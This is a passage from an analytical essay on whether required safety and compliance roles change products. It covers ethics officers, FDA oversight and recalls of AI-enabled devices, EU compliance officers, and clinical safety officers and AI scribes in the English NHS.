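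Officers themselves describe a milder problem. Linda Treviño, Niki den Nieuwenboer and their colleagues interviewed 40 ethics and compliance officers, who reported major challenges to the legitimacy of their role (Diepenbrock 2017, *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*). Den Nieuwenboer said that business leaders commonly assume "they don't hire crooks" and so have little to worry about. The officers also struggled to show what they had achieved, because when they do their job well, nothing goes wrong.

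Some officers therefore reported whatever they could count, such as the number of staff trained or of calls to the ethics hotline. More calls might mean that employees trust the hotline or that more of them are misbehaving. Meyer and Rowan had anticipated such reporting. They wrote that a department gains power inside an organisation by scoring well on measures that outsiders respect, whether or not it contributes anything measurable to the work, which gives an officer who needs a budget next year a good reason to hold more training.

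Other officers avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles. They may have given up, since someone who can't name the subject is unlikely to stop a profitable product, but this could equally have been a shrewd way to get invited to meetings. We can't tell which from forty interviews with officers, partly because their colleagues might have described it differently.

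### Whether a symbolic post can grow

Even when a firm creates a post for show, the person who fills it may have a professional conscience and several years to make friends, learn how the product works and become useful to people who at first saw no need for the job. Meyer and Rowan themselves observe that people who believe in such an arrangement try to make it work behind the scenes.

American antidiscrimination specialists are a good test because the outside pressure that created their jobs later weakened. In *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, Kelly and Dobbin trace how employers hired these specialists in the 1970s, when the federal government was actively enforcing the law. The Reagan administration cut enforcement in the early 1980s, but by then the programmes had supporters inside the firms and survived, eventually under the name of diversity management.

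It is less clear whether their original purpose survived. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that managers broadened diversity to include styles of dress, for example, and recast racism and sexism as personality clashes. So the specialists kept their posts partly by changing what the posts were for. A CSO could likewise become popular for preparing the paperwork for NHS buyers, and gradually stop asking awkward questions about the product.

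The research that Krieger and colleagues review also gives a reason to doubt that time alone is enough. Programmes that held employers accountable for concrete goals increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. An officer may likewise need someone outside the firm, such as a regulator, to keep asking for results. But when Susan Silbey of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-author observed safety practices at several sites, they found that staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their dealings with the regulator were. A regulator who visits only once is unlikely to be much of an ally to a struggling officer.

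In its first year, a post that will slowly gain influence can look the same as one that never will. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to follow the same posts for several years and record when the officer first saw each design, what the officer objected to and what the firm then changed. If the post is gaining influence, by year five the officer should be seeing designs earlier and the firm should be acting on more of the officer's objections. In a ceremonial post, the officer may produce more paperwork without having any more effect on the products.

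Two events would be especially useful for judging whether the role is ceremonial. If a well-liked officer leaves and the successor keeps the same access, the influence comes from the post, not just from one persuasive person. An officer with real allies should also still win some arguments after a scandal fades or a regulator loses staff.

Comparing old posts with new ones would be quicker but more likely to mislead. If firms can abolish useless posts, the old ones that remain will look better than the average post was. Required roles suit this comparison better because firms can't simply abolish them. Supporters would also have to say beforehand how many years they think a post needs to become effective. Otherwise, they could answer every disappointing result by asking for more time.

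### Signs of ceremony in a firm's records

Anyone with access to a firm's files can check whether the role has become ceremonial without waiting five years. Copied text is the easiest sign to find. Suppliers of similar products will list similar hazards, and a template can be a sensible place to start. But a supplier that has changed little except the product's name may not have assessed the product, especially if the hazard log includes a hazard the product can't have or omits an obvious one. For example, a dose calculator's log that never mentions units was probably written for another product.

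The date of the signature is more revealing. If the officer signed the safety case a week after the product went live, the signature can't have influenced the launch. An urgent repair might excuse a late signature once or twice, but if it happens at most releases, the firm is treating the signature as paperwork.

A file with no recorded refusals is harder to interpret, because an objection may exist only in an email or in somebody's memory. The lack of refusals is stronger evidence that the role is ceremonial when the firm has made many releases and the early versions of its hazard logs also show no design changes.

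The officer's budget may be the best single thing to ask about. *Organizations and ethics*, a dissertation on American ethics and compliance officers from 1990 to 2008, found that firms appointed these officers in response to broad outside pressures, but that factors particular to each firm determined the officers' resources. The law can make a firm appoint somebody without making it give that person any time or staff. If a CSO has two hours a week to review forty releases, the CSO will have barely read most of the documents they sign.

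## The case that outside regulators do the work: FDA oversight of medical software

People who hold the third view think that firms change their products when an outsider can keep those products off the market or have them removed. A product manager can overrule the firm's own clinician but not the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines and medical devices. Fear of the regulator may therefore lead a company to make careful products even if its safety officer has only two hours a week for the job. On this view, the officer is useful mainly for getting products through the agency's review.

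American medical software is a good test because the FDA can keep a product off the market but doesn't require the manufacturer to employ a clinician. In England, by contrast, a clinician must sign off on hospital software, and the main outside check is the customer.

### How software becomes a device

The FDA's authority over software depends on what the maker intends the software to do. Under the legal definition, reproduced in the FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Congress has excluded some software functions from this definition. A program that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays is a device because its maker intends it to help with diagnosis, while a program that sends out hospital bills is not.

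Since 1976 the law has sorted devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices must meet only general controls, basic duties such as registering with the FDA. Class II devices must usually also meet special controls written for their type. For the X-ray program, these might include a test of accuracy. Class III devices, the riskiest, need the FDA's approval before sale.

A company that needs the FDA's permission to sell a device has three main routes. The most common, called 510(k) after a section of the statute, is for a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If no such device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. The FDA then judges the product on the evidence for it and, if satisfied, creates a new category with its own special controls. Competitors can later use 510(k) by showing that their products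 are equivalent to the first. Class III devices go through premarket approval, where the company must provide its own evidence that the device is safe and effective.

On any of these routes, a reviewer might ask how the X-ray program performs on pictures from portable machines, which are often blurry. If the company has no data, it can run a test, improve the program or tell hospitals not to use it on those pictures. A good clinical safety officer (CSO) would ask the same question. But a manager can tell the CSO that there is no time, whereas the company can't start selling until it satisfies the FDA.

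This works less well for products that keep changing. The makers of an AI model may want to retrain it every few months, and a new application each time would be slow. Regulators have therefore turned to plans agreed in advance, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The regulator reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release any update that stays within the plan. The FDA accepts such plans, and Britain has drafted rules for them that cover software only, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. The European Commission has proposed something similar for any device that an outside body assesses.

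Under these plans, the regulator approves the first version of a product and the limits on later changes, but someone inside the firm decides whether each update stays within those limits. The regulator therefore has to rely more on that person when a product changes often.

### The posts in the FDA's quality rule

The FDA also regulates how manufacturers work. Its first such rule, in 1978, did not cover design. In 1990 Congress let the agency regulate design too, after findings that faulty design had caused a significant proportion of recalls (FDA, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments*, 2024). The FDA added the design rules in 1996.

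Supporters of outside regulation can take some credit for this, since the recalls revealed the problem. But the remedy was to make firms review their own designs. The FDA wrote in 2024 that "quality cannot be inspected or tested into products or services" and that a firm establishes it during design. An inspector who arrives after the product is finished, like a CSO who arrives in the last week, has missed the best time to improve it.

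The current version, the Quality Management System Regulation, took effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts an international standard, ISO 13485, which many manufacturers already had to follow to sell abroad. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, and expects net savings of about $532 million to $554 million a year because firms no longer have to satisfy two sets of rules.

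ISO 13485 does require every manufacturer to appoint a quality management representative, according to Callaghan Innovation's *Understanding QMS Requirements Under ISO 13485:2016* (2025). The representative must be a manager, though not necessarily in top management, and ensures that the firm puts its quality system into practice and that employees understand it. They need enough authority to act independently and must have no conflict of interest, but may hold another job in the firm. A small company could find it hard to meet these conditions if the representative also runs production.

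The FDA's old rule already required manufacturers' senior management to appoint such a representative, according to *Quality Management Representative*, a guide from the Johner Institute, a consultancy. Under the old inspection method, described in the FDA's *Inspections*, inspectors interviewed the representative before examining any part of the quality system. They wanted an overview of the system and a sense of how well management understood it. The representative was therefore partly a guide for outside inspectors, as the third view would predict.

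ISO 9001, the quality management standard for all industries, dropped its requirement for a management representative in 2015. The Johner Institute explains that the aim was to stop top managers from shifting their responsibility onto the representative. Meyer and Rowan similarly argue that managers hire professionals partly so that they can stop checking the work themselves. ISO 13485, the standard for medical devices, kept the requirement, so device makers must still have a representative.

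The FDA also dropped an explicit requirement for an independent reviewer. Under the old rule, each design review had to include someone not directly responsible for the stage under review. When several commenters on the new rule pointed out that this requirement was gone, the FDA agreed and noted that ISO 13485 calls for representatives of the functions concerned and "other specialist personnel". The FDA still considers independent review important, but lets manufacturers choose who attends.

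A manufacturer doesn't have to include a doctor or nurse among those specialists, though a sensible maker of X-ray software probably would. The quality management representative doesn't have to be a clinician either.

| Product | Required role | Must the person be a clinician? | Main outsider who can block the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the US | Quality management representative | No | The FDA |
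| Medical devices in the EU | Person responsible for regulatory compliance; usually also a quality management representative | No | An outside assessor for most medical software; national authorities after sale |
| Hospital software in England | Clinical safety officer | Yes | The hospital that buys it |

The law requires a clinician only where outside oversight is weakest. Legislators may have seen clinicians as a cheap substitute for a regulator, or the two systems may have developed separately. Either way, comparing American devices with English hospital software couldn't isolate the clinician's effect, because the products differ, as does almost everything else about their supervision.

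### What inspectors can read

If a manufacturer delays, limits or refuses an inspection, the law treats its devices as "adulterated", according to FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), the agency's manual for its inspectors. Obstructing an inspection is therefore enough to put the firm's products in breach of the law. A CSO has no comparable threat to use when colleagues fail to send the files.

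FDA inspectors can now also read a firm's internal audits, supplier audits and management review reports during routine inspections. The FDA's own rule exempted these records until February 2026. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* confirms that the exemption has ended, and inspectors may look at records from before the change. The agency reasons that manufacturers already have to show these documents to other regulators.

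This should help an employee who raised a problem that managers ignored. If an internal auditor wrote that nobody was testing the X-ray program on blurry pictures, and the managers did nothing, an inspector may now find both facts in the file. That gives managers a new reason to act on the audit. But the old exemption gave firms some room to be frank in their audits, and managers now also have a reason to ask auditors to write less or to discuss awkward findings only in person.

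Early results suggest that inspectors check how well firms do the work as well as whether they have procedures. At a conference in May 2026, an FDA official said the most common findings under the new rule included problems with risk management, outsourcing and purchasing, and complaint handling (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*). A firm can have a procedure in each of these areas and still do the work badly. But the list doesn't show how often firms responded by changing a product and how often they only rewrote the procedure.

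### The European officer and the outside assessor

The European Union combines an outside assessor with an inside officer, the person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC), who has a duty when a device is released. The Medical Device Coordination Group suggests that PRRCs who sample a device's files before release check whether the test reports are valid and follow the current version of each standard, and whether the firm finished every planned test. If the product has changed, the PRRC can check that the technical file reflects the change. After release, the PRRC may examine whether the manufacturer is collecting enough information from users to notice problems.

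The group also wants the officer to be close to the work. A corporate group with several manufacturing companies needs a PRRC for each. A manufacturer outside the EU should also have its PRRC outside the EU, preferably near the factory. Several people can share the role if the firm writes down who is responsible for what. This is practical for a big company, but each person could assume that a problem is someone else's responsibility.

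Most medical software in the EU must also pass review by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices. So when a European manufacturer fixes a fault before release, the PRRC may have found it, or the firm may have expected the notified body to find it. It is harder to tell which because a good PRRC checks the file for much the same gaps as the notified body will.

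The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro* (2025) would loosen both checks. It would remove the detailed qualification requirements for PRRCs. Small and medium-sized firms would still need access to a PRRC, but that person would no longer have to be permanently and continuously available to them, as the UK government explains in its summary.

The proposal could also let more software avoid assessment by a notified body. The present rules put most medical software, including most apps that help patients manage their own conditions, in class IIa, which requires this outside assessment. According to *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, some of it could move to class I, which doesn't. The higher classes would be for software intended for "serious" or "critical" situations.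 The firm thinks this leaves too much room for interpretation.

For software that does move to a lower risk class, the person responsible for regulatory compliance (PRRC) would be the main check still legally required before release, and the law would require less of that person. If product quality depends mostly on outside assessors, this software should get worse.

The proposal would also loosen oversight after sale. Notified bodies' certificates, which now last at most five years, would generally have no end date, though reviews and audits would continue. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents, except where someone has died or become seriously ill or the public is at risk. The Commission's reasons come from its evaluation of the current law, which was not yet finished when it made the proposal. The evaluation indicates that the rules make devices safer,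 but often at disproportionate cost and with long delays.

The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The UK government expected the EU to adopt it in the second quarter of 2027.

Great Britain doesn't require a PRRC, and the device rules it is drafting don't add one. Comparing British and European devices wouldn't reliably show whether the officer matters, because most manufacturers sell the same products in both places. A British hospital that buys a European device also gets any benefit of the PRRC's work.

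### The Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA has tried to rely more on the firm and less on inspecting each product. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert. Software makers update their products much faster than makers of scanners or hip implants, and the FDA thought a law from 1976 suited them badly. If a company could show that it developed software well, the agency might be able to review its products more quickly, or in some cases not at all.

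The FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines the plan's four parts. The FDA would first appraise the company, then decide whether a given product needed a review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and track the product's performance in use. The appraisal covered the whole organisation, including its leadership, staff, risk management, testing and handling of changes, so no single officer could pass it on the firm's behalf.

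Only nine companies took part, partly because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from another office before they ask the same questions of ten or more people or firms.

In one of two tests of the idea, the FDA went back to applications it had already reviewed and asked whether a summary of a company appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. Reviewers could work with a short statement that the company was precertified, if they weren't expected to check the basis for it, or with a detailed report they could examine. A medium-length summary was the worst option and raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal.

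The second test used new products. Companies submitted ordinary De Novo requests, and the FDA compared its normal review with a mock application built from the appraisal and the shortened review. The FDA still used the normal review to decide whether a product could go on sale, so the test put no patients at extra risk.

The FDA found few suitable products because it had limited the pilot to De Novo requests, and only nine companies could submit them. The De Novo route also caused a legal problem. Any special controls that the FDA wrote for a pilot company's product would have applied to every later equivalent product, including those of companies that the FDA had never appraised. The agency also couldn't make participants hand over information that existing law didn't require. They volunteered a lot of it, but in forms that were hard to compare.

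During the appraisals, FDA staff met engineers, clinical specialists, designers, customer service workers and others, and collected 250 indicators and ways of measuring them, such as counts of defects, complaints and withdrawn updates. The staff learned more from data on how a process had performed over time than from reading the written procedures. This supports the sceptics' complaint about inspectors who look only at documents.

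The FDA also noticed that companies differed in the evidence they could show. Some could show that they had followed their procedures. Others could also show that they collected figures and used them to support the safety of the product. The most advanced could point to specific times when the figures had led them to improve a process or a device. A researcher would want that last kind of evidence from a CSO's hazard log, and the FDA's experience suggests that some firms can produce it when an outsider asks.

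In September 2022 the FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot, concluding that its plan was not practical under existing law, and it wanted new powers from Congress. At least one expert, who had warned early on that the agency lacked the legal authority, felt vindicated, according to *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The FDA found that appraising the firm could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It considered those reviews particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel devices. It could not yet identify the low-risk devices for which a good appraisal alone would be enough. A company that has excellent engineers and takes safety seriously can still make a program that misses collapsed lungs in small children, and someone has to test the program to find out.

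This is decent support for the third view, but weaker than it may seem. The pilot never compared what happened to patients under the two systems. It failed largely because of legal limits and a lack of products. The FDA's first appraisals also had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to base decisions on. A better-designed appraisal might do better, and the FDA still likes the idea and thinks appraisals could make individual reviews fewer and shorter. The FDA was also judging whether its own reviews are necessary, although it had started out hoping to do fewer of them.

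### Recalls of AI devices

If outside review is what keeps products safe, gaps in that review should lead to faulty products. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for this pattern. In November 2024 they matched all 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall database. They also read the FDA's public summaries to see whether each maker had reported testing its device on patients' data, either in a forward-looking trial or on existing records.

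Only 60 of the devices (6.3%) were recalled, but some were recalled several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 were for wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general, according to Lee and colleagues. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

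Devices with no reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with tested devices, after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Among recalled devices, the untested ones averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with about 2 for the others.

Nearly all these devices took the 510(k) route, which doesn't require a prospective test on patients. Many companies seem to have done only what the FDA asked for. They already had to have a management representative, but that evidently didn't make them run the extra tests. This fits the third view rather well, because it suggests that the regulator's demands set the standard. It is also a criticism of the FDA, which cleared the devices.

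Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls and nearly 99% of the recalled units. These figures are harder to interpret, but Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too early. Among recalled devices, 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public companies had no clinical testing, compared with 40% of those from private companies.

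But public companies may also sell more units to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault. They may also have bigger safety departments that look harder for faults and report them properly. In that case, a recall would be partly a sign that the firm's own staff were finding and reporting faults. A company may have no recalls because its product has no faults or because nobody reads the complaints.

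The study has other weaknesses. It relies on public summaries, so a device would count as untested if its summary didn't mention the testing. It also leaves out software updates not labelled as recalls, which is a serious gap for software. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers, but didn't identify an error in them.

A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, covered 903 AI devices and also found that those missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Devices that people had used incorrectly had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high, though the 95% credible interval (0.97 to 10.71) includes no difference. The nurse in the hazard workshop is supposed to foresee such misuse, so if the result holds up, it would be a reason to involve a clinician in design even where the regulator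 is strong.

Neither study recorded whether the manufacturer had a clinician with any say over the product, so they can't compare the regulator's influence with that of an officer. A better test would examine firms that moved to a weaker regulator while their other duties stayed the same. American investment advisers might seem suitable, because some register with the SEC and others with a state. But an adviser that moves to a state regulator also no longer has to designate a chief compliance officer, unless the state requires one. If its clients then fared worse, either the weaker regulator or the loss of the requirement could be the cause. A researcher would need to check whether most advisers kept their officer anyway, which would make the weaker regulator the more likely cause.

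### The limits of an outside check

The value of the FDA's power to refuse a product depends on the standard it applies. On the 510(k) route, a new device must be substantially equivalent to an older one. If the X-ray program is equivalent to a program from 2022, which was equivalent to one from 2019, the reviewer may be comparing it with something that nobody ever tested on patients. Each comparison can be reasonable even if the evidence for the first device was thin. The route is still more than a formality, because the FDA can ask for performance data and special controls may require them. Lee and colleagues would go further and require prospective tests, or clearances that expire if the maker doesn't supply confirming data.

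A firm can also try to avoid FDA review by changing how it describes its product, because the definition of a device depends on intended use. Two companies could sell wristbands with the same sensor and algorithm, one to "detect an irregular heartbeat" and the other to "help you get to know your heart", and the first would be much more likely to count as a device. In that case, the threat of review changes the advertisement but not the wristband. This may become more common in Europe if the proposed reform passes, since companies would have a good reason to describe their software as meant for non-serious situations.

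In principle, an inside officer is better placed here, because a clinician can object to a misleading heart reading however the wristband is marketed, and even if it isn't legally a medical device. In practice, the firm may have hired its regulatory specialist partly to find wording that avoids FDA oversight.

The third difficulty is that the regulator sees mostly what insiders have written down. Manufacturers must document design changes once they have approved the product's initial requirements, but the FDA doesn't expect them to record every change proposed in the very early stages. This is sensible, because reporting on every sketch would burden engineers. But a clinician can improve a design most easily in those early stages, and the FDA may never learn whether one was involved or what the engineers did with the advice.

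The same is true after sale. Suppose a nurse phones the company to say the program missed a collapsed lung. Whoever takes the call has to realise that this may be an injury the company must report to the FDA. If they log it as a technical support request, the agency may not hear about it, and an inspector who comes two years later would have to pick that one call out of thousands.

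## Whether the safety work gets done: clinical safety in the English NHS

England's two safety standards for health software date from 2009, but no central body monitors whether suppliers and hospitals follow them, and nobody like an FDA inspector visits the hospitals that buy the software. England is therefore a good place to study whether people do safety work that the law requires when nobody checks.

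### What the hospitals reported

In October 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues published the first national count, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Early that year they had sent freedom of information requests, which public bodies have a legal duty to answer, to 239 NHS organisations. These were 187 trusts that run hospitals and other services, 10 ambulance trusts, and 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for care in their areas. By June, 204 had replied.

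The researchers asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many of those tools had a safety case report. They called a tool fully assured if the organisation held both the supplier's report under DCB0129 and its own report under DCB0160.

The 178 organisations that gave a total were using 14,747 tools. This is a count of deployments, so an app that 40 hospitals use counts 40 times. That makes sense here, because each hospital has to assess the app for itself.

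In the typical organisation, only 25.6% of tools were fully assured. Of all tools, 17.3% were fully assured and 70.1% had no documented assurance.

The 25.6% is the median share of assured tools among the 147 organisations that gave enough data. It counts each organisation once, so a care board with two tools matters as much as a trust with 600. The 17.3% counts each tool once, so the biggest trusts dominate it.

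Suppose three organisations have assured 5 of 10 tools, 10 of 40, and 50 of 500 respectively. Their shares are 50%, 25% and 10%, so the median is 25%. But together they have assured only 65 of 550 tools, or about 12%. The real figures differ because organisations with a lot of software had generally assured a smaller share of it.

| Safety case reports the organisation held | Share of tools | Tools counted |
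|---|---|---|
| The supplier's and its own | 17.3% | 1,612 of 9,292 |
| The supplier's only | 8.7% | 746 of 8,560 |
| Its own only | 4.6% | 415 of 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 of 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. The headline figure of more than 10,000 tools in the NHS without documented assurance is an estimate. Oskrochi and colleagues counted 5,982 such tools, then assumed that the problem was equally common among the tools for which they lacked full data.

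The true position could well be worse. Thirty-five organisations never replied, and another 25 replied without giving any figures, in some cases because they had no central register of their clinical systems. An organisation that can't list its software probably hasn't assessed much of it. Some organisations knew how many tools had reports but not how many tools they had in total. For these, the researchers used the number of tools with at least one report as the total, which leaves out every unassessed tool and overstates the share that had been assessed.

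Thirteen organisations reported that all their tools were fully assured, and 16 reported that none were. Oskrochi and colleagues take the 13 as proof that full compliance is achievable. But eight of them were integrated care boards, and the median board had only three tools. The other five were trusts, and the one with the most tools had 50. Most organisations in the study had fewer, so the example is fair criticism of many of them, but it doesn't show that a trust with 600 tools could fully assure them all.

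### Why so many files are missing

Some organisations added explanatory comments. Several defined health software narrowly. One of them counted only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient record systems). One organisation didn't ask for the supplier's safety documents when it bought software, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and it didn't record whether they had. Another had started its safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. Others looked at an old system only after a serious incident or when they next changed it. One trust had asked suppliers for their safety documents and found that the suppliers had none.

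Shahidipour, writing for an official NHS advice service, states that buyers routinely check compliance with DCB0129. But the hospitals had no evidence of compliance for about three-quarters of their tools. They may have checked without keeping the records, but at least one admitted to not asking.

Oskrochi and colleagues call these explanations substandard and say the definitions are clear. That seems a little harsh on the question of scope, because they also point out that later NHS guidance limited the standards to tools that affect "real-time or near-real-time direct care", a phrase that is not in the original specification. Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, notes that real-time care looks very different in an ambulance and in a clinic for long-term conditions. Sensible people could therefore disagree about whether the same product needs a safety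 case.

The legal duty was also weaker than the study implies. Hospitals only had to "have regard to" the standards, though a hospital that doesn't know what software it has can't have done even that for each product. Nobody enforced the duty either, so we can't tell from the study how much of the missing work was due to the weak wording and how much to the lack of checks.

The same researchers later published figures on how much time clinical safety officers (CSOs) have for this work, which BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* summarised in August 2026. Organisations had about one full-time CSO on average, with 1.3 in trusts and 0.4 in integrated care boards. Only 163 organisations gave figures, and their comments suggested that even these were too high, because most CSOs also had another job.

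Since the average trust reported 107 tools, a full-time CSO would have about 80 to look after. With about 220 working days a year, that leaves less than three days for each tool, even if the CSO did nothing else. This calculation is rough. An established tool may need less time in most years, while a new prescribing system would need far more.

At 11 organisations, the CSO role was part of a senior leader's job, such as chief nurse or associate medical director. These leaders have easy access to the people who run the organisation, which most people in required roles lack, but they also have the least time to read hazard logs.

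CSOs also start with little training. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, a clinician typically qualifies after 9 to 12 hours of instruction, much of it in online modules taken alone. The new CSO may then have to tell a senior manager, halfway through a purchase, that the product isn't safe enough. The researchers, two of whom run businesses that provide CSOs, say from experience that this takes confidence, which inexperienced CSOs often lack. In a 2024 survey described in Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK*, CSOs made similar complaints about capacity and a lack of support from senior leaders.

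Some hospitals have only just begun this work. Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Trust appointed a dedicated CSO in July 2024, about 15 years after the standards first appeared. In response to an information request, it said it was in the early stages of setting up a clinical risk management system.

The theory of ceremonial compliance fits this evidence rather badly, because these hospitals mostly don't have the tidy files that sceptics expected to find alongside unchanged decisions. In Meyer and Rowan's account, organisations keep up appearances because outsiders reward them for it. Hardly anyone outside the NHS hospitals asked to see a safety case, so the hospitals stopped keeping up even the appearance of compliance. A simpler explanation is that a clinician with another job had dozens of tools to assess and nobody was waiting for the results.

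The duty may still have led hospitals to do many assessments they would otherwise have skipped. They reported 1,612 fully assured tools even though nobody was enforcing the standards. The study doesn't include a comparable country without the duty, so we can't say how many of those assessments resulted from it.

### How dangerous the gap is

Ben Jeeves chairs the CSO Council, a national group of these officers. When the study came out, he called the findings "alarming but not surprising" in Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. He expected the gap to remain unless the number of CSOs grew with the number of tools.

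The council had already advised hospitals not to aim for a complete set of safety cases. Many hospitals run software that they installed years ago and never assessed, which the council calls "legacy debt". In Digital Health's *NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk* (2025), Jeeves said hospitals were unlikely to achieve full compliance in many such cases. The council suggested giving each old system a risk score, putting the problems on a register that top management reviews, and writing safety cases for the systems that would benefit most. It thought a system that had run for years without trouble probably carried less risk.

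Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, because software faults can stay hidden for a long time. From 2009 to 2016, a mistake in how one GP record system matched medical codes produced wrong scores on QRISK2, a widely used risk calculator, affecting at least 260,000 people. Incompatible systems in the national breast screening programme affected 122,000 women over nine years.

These cases are a strong argument against relying on a clean record. A wrong risk score looks like a right one, so a doctor could use the calculator every day without noticing the error. The cases are weaker evidence for safety cases, because the researchers don't report whether either system had one at the time, or whether a CSO would have thought to test the code matching. The council's advice also seems reasonable for a hospital with one CSO and 300 unassessed systems, as long as "lower risk" doesn't become a permanent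 excuse for leaving systems unassessed. Council members warned in Digital Health's *How yesterday’s systems are causing today’s clinical safety issues* that the gap between assured and unassured systems will widen if nobody acts.

Pavard objects more broadly that a missing safety case is a "data point, not a diagnosis", and that nobody has yet measured how much harm it does. There is also no published evidence that employing more CSOs improves outcomes for patients, and every clinician who becomes one has less time to treat patients. Much of the work is also duplicated. When 40 hospitals buy the same product, 40 CSOs may write down the same training needs and network requirements. Pavard would keep the standards but concentrate the effort on risky products and let hospitals share assessments. Oskrochi and colleagues also want hospitals to share assessments, so the two sides disagree less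 than they appear to.

Oskrochi sells CSO services, and a co-author, Keith Grimes, owns a clinical safety consultancy and holds shares in Tortus, which makes an AI note-taking tool. They declared these interests. Pavard writes for a consultancy that also sells clinical safety services, so self-interest gives little reason to trust one over the other. The study's figures came from the hospitals, which had little reason to make themselves look bad.

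The Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which looks into safety risks across the NHS and doesn't sell these services, found a similar problem when it examined the systems that hospitals use to prescribe medicines. It found that hospitals complied inconsistently with the digital safety standards, according to National Health Executive.

### AI note-taking tools

NHS England became more involved when doctors started using AI to write their notes. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, and often a letter to the patient. NHS documents call this ambient voice technology.

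In June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS organisations that AI scribes which did not meet NHS standards were "still being widely used", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Many of the companies selling them had not complied with basic NHS rules. According to a summary of the instructions by SSLMCs, which represents general practitioners in Surrey and Sussex, doctors were not to use non-compliant scribes, and organisations had to complete a DCB0160 risk assessment before using any scribe. A scribe that summarised consultations also needed at least Class 1 medical device status, the lowest class.

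NHS England backed the letter with a warning that the local trust, the practice or the individual clinician would be liable if something went wrong with a non-compliant scribe, as Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) reports. But NHS England was still relying on hospitals and practices to police themselves, and it is unclear how many of them stopped using a scribe.

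The letter did at least tell people about the rules. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, write that it exposed how many clinicians had been unaware of their legal obligations. Each general practice must also assess the software it uses, but NHS England concedes that a practice may have nobody with the expertise to do so. The Oskrochi study left out general practices, so their compliance could be better or worse than the hospitals'.

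NHS England then made it easier to find a compliant scribe. In January 2026 it opened a national registry with 19 suppliers and urged hospitals to use it (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026). It estimated that scribes could save clinicians two or three minutes per consultation. To join, a supplier needed Class 1 status, evidence of benefit in the NHS and a current assessment against NHS England's criteria for digital technology (*Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*). Those criteria include DCB0129. Hospitals can now look up the evidence each supplier submitted instead of having to remember to ask for it.

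This partly meets Oskrochi and colleagues' call for a central database of suppliers' safety cases. But the suppliers certify themselves, and Price-Forbes called the registry a "tactical response" in Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. The registry listed 30 suppliers by October 2026. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* tells hospitals that they remain responsible for all assurance and decisions.

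The device rules turned out to be looser than the 2025 letter had suggested. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, published new guidance. NHS England and the MHRA wrote in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Scribes that support diagnosis or treatment are still medical devices.

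For a scribe that isn't a device, the safety assessments by the supplier and the hospital matter more, because no device regulator oversees the product. The letter leaves a great deal to hospital boards, which are to make sure that clinical safety processes are in place, that staff know the notes may contain mistakes, and that contracts let the hospital deal with updates to the AI model. Many of these boards run organisations that, a year earlier, had no safety case for most of their software.

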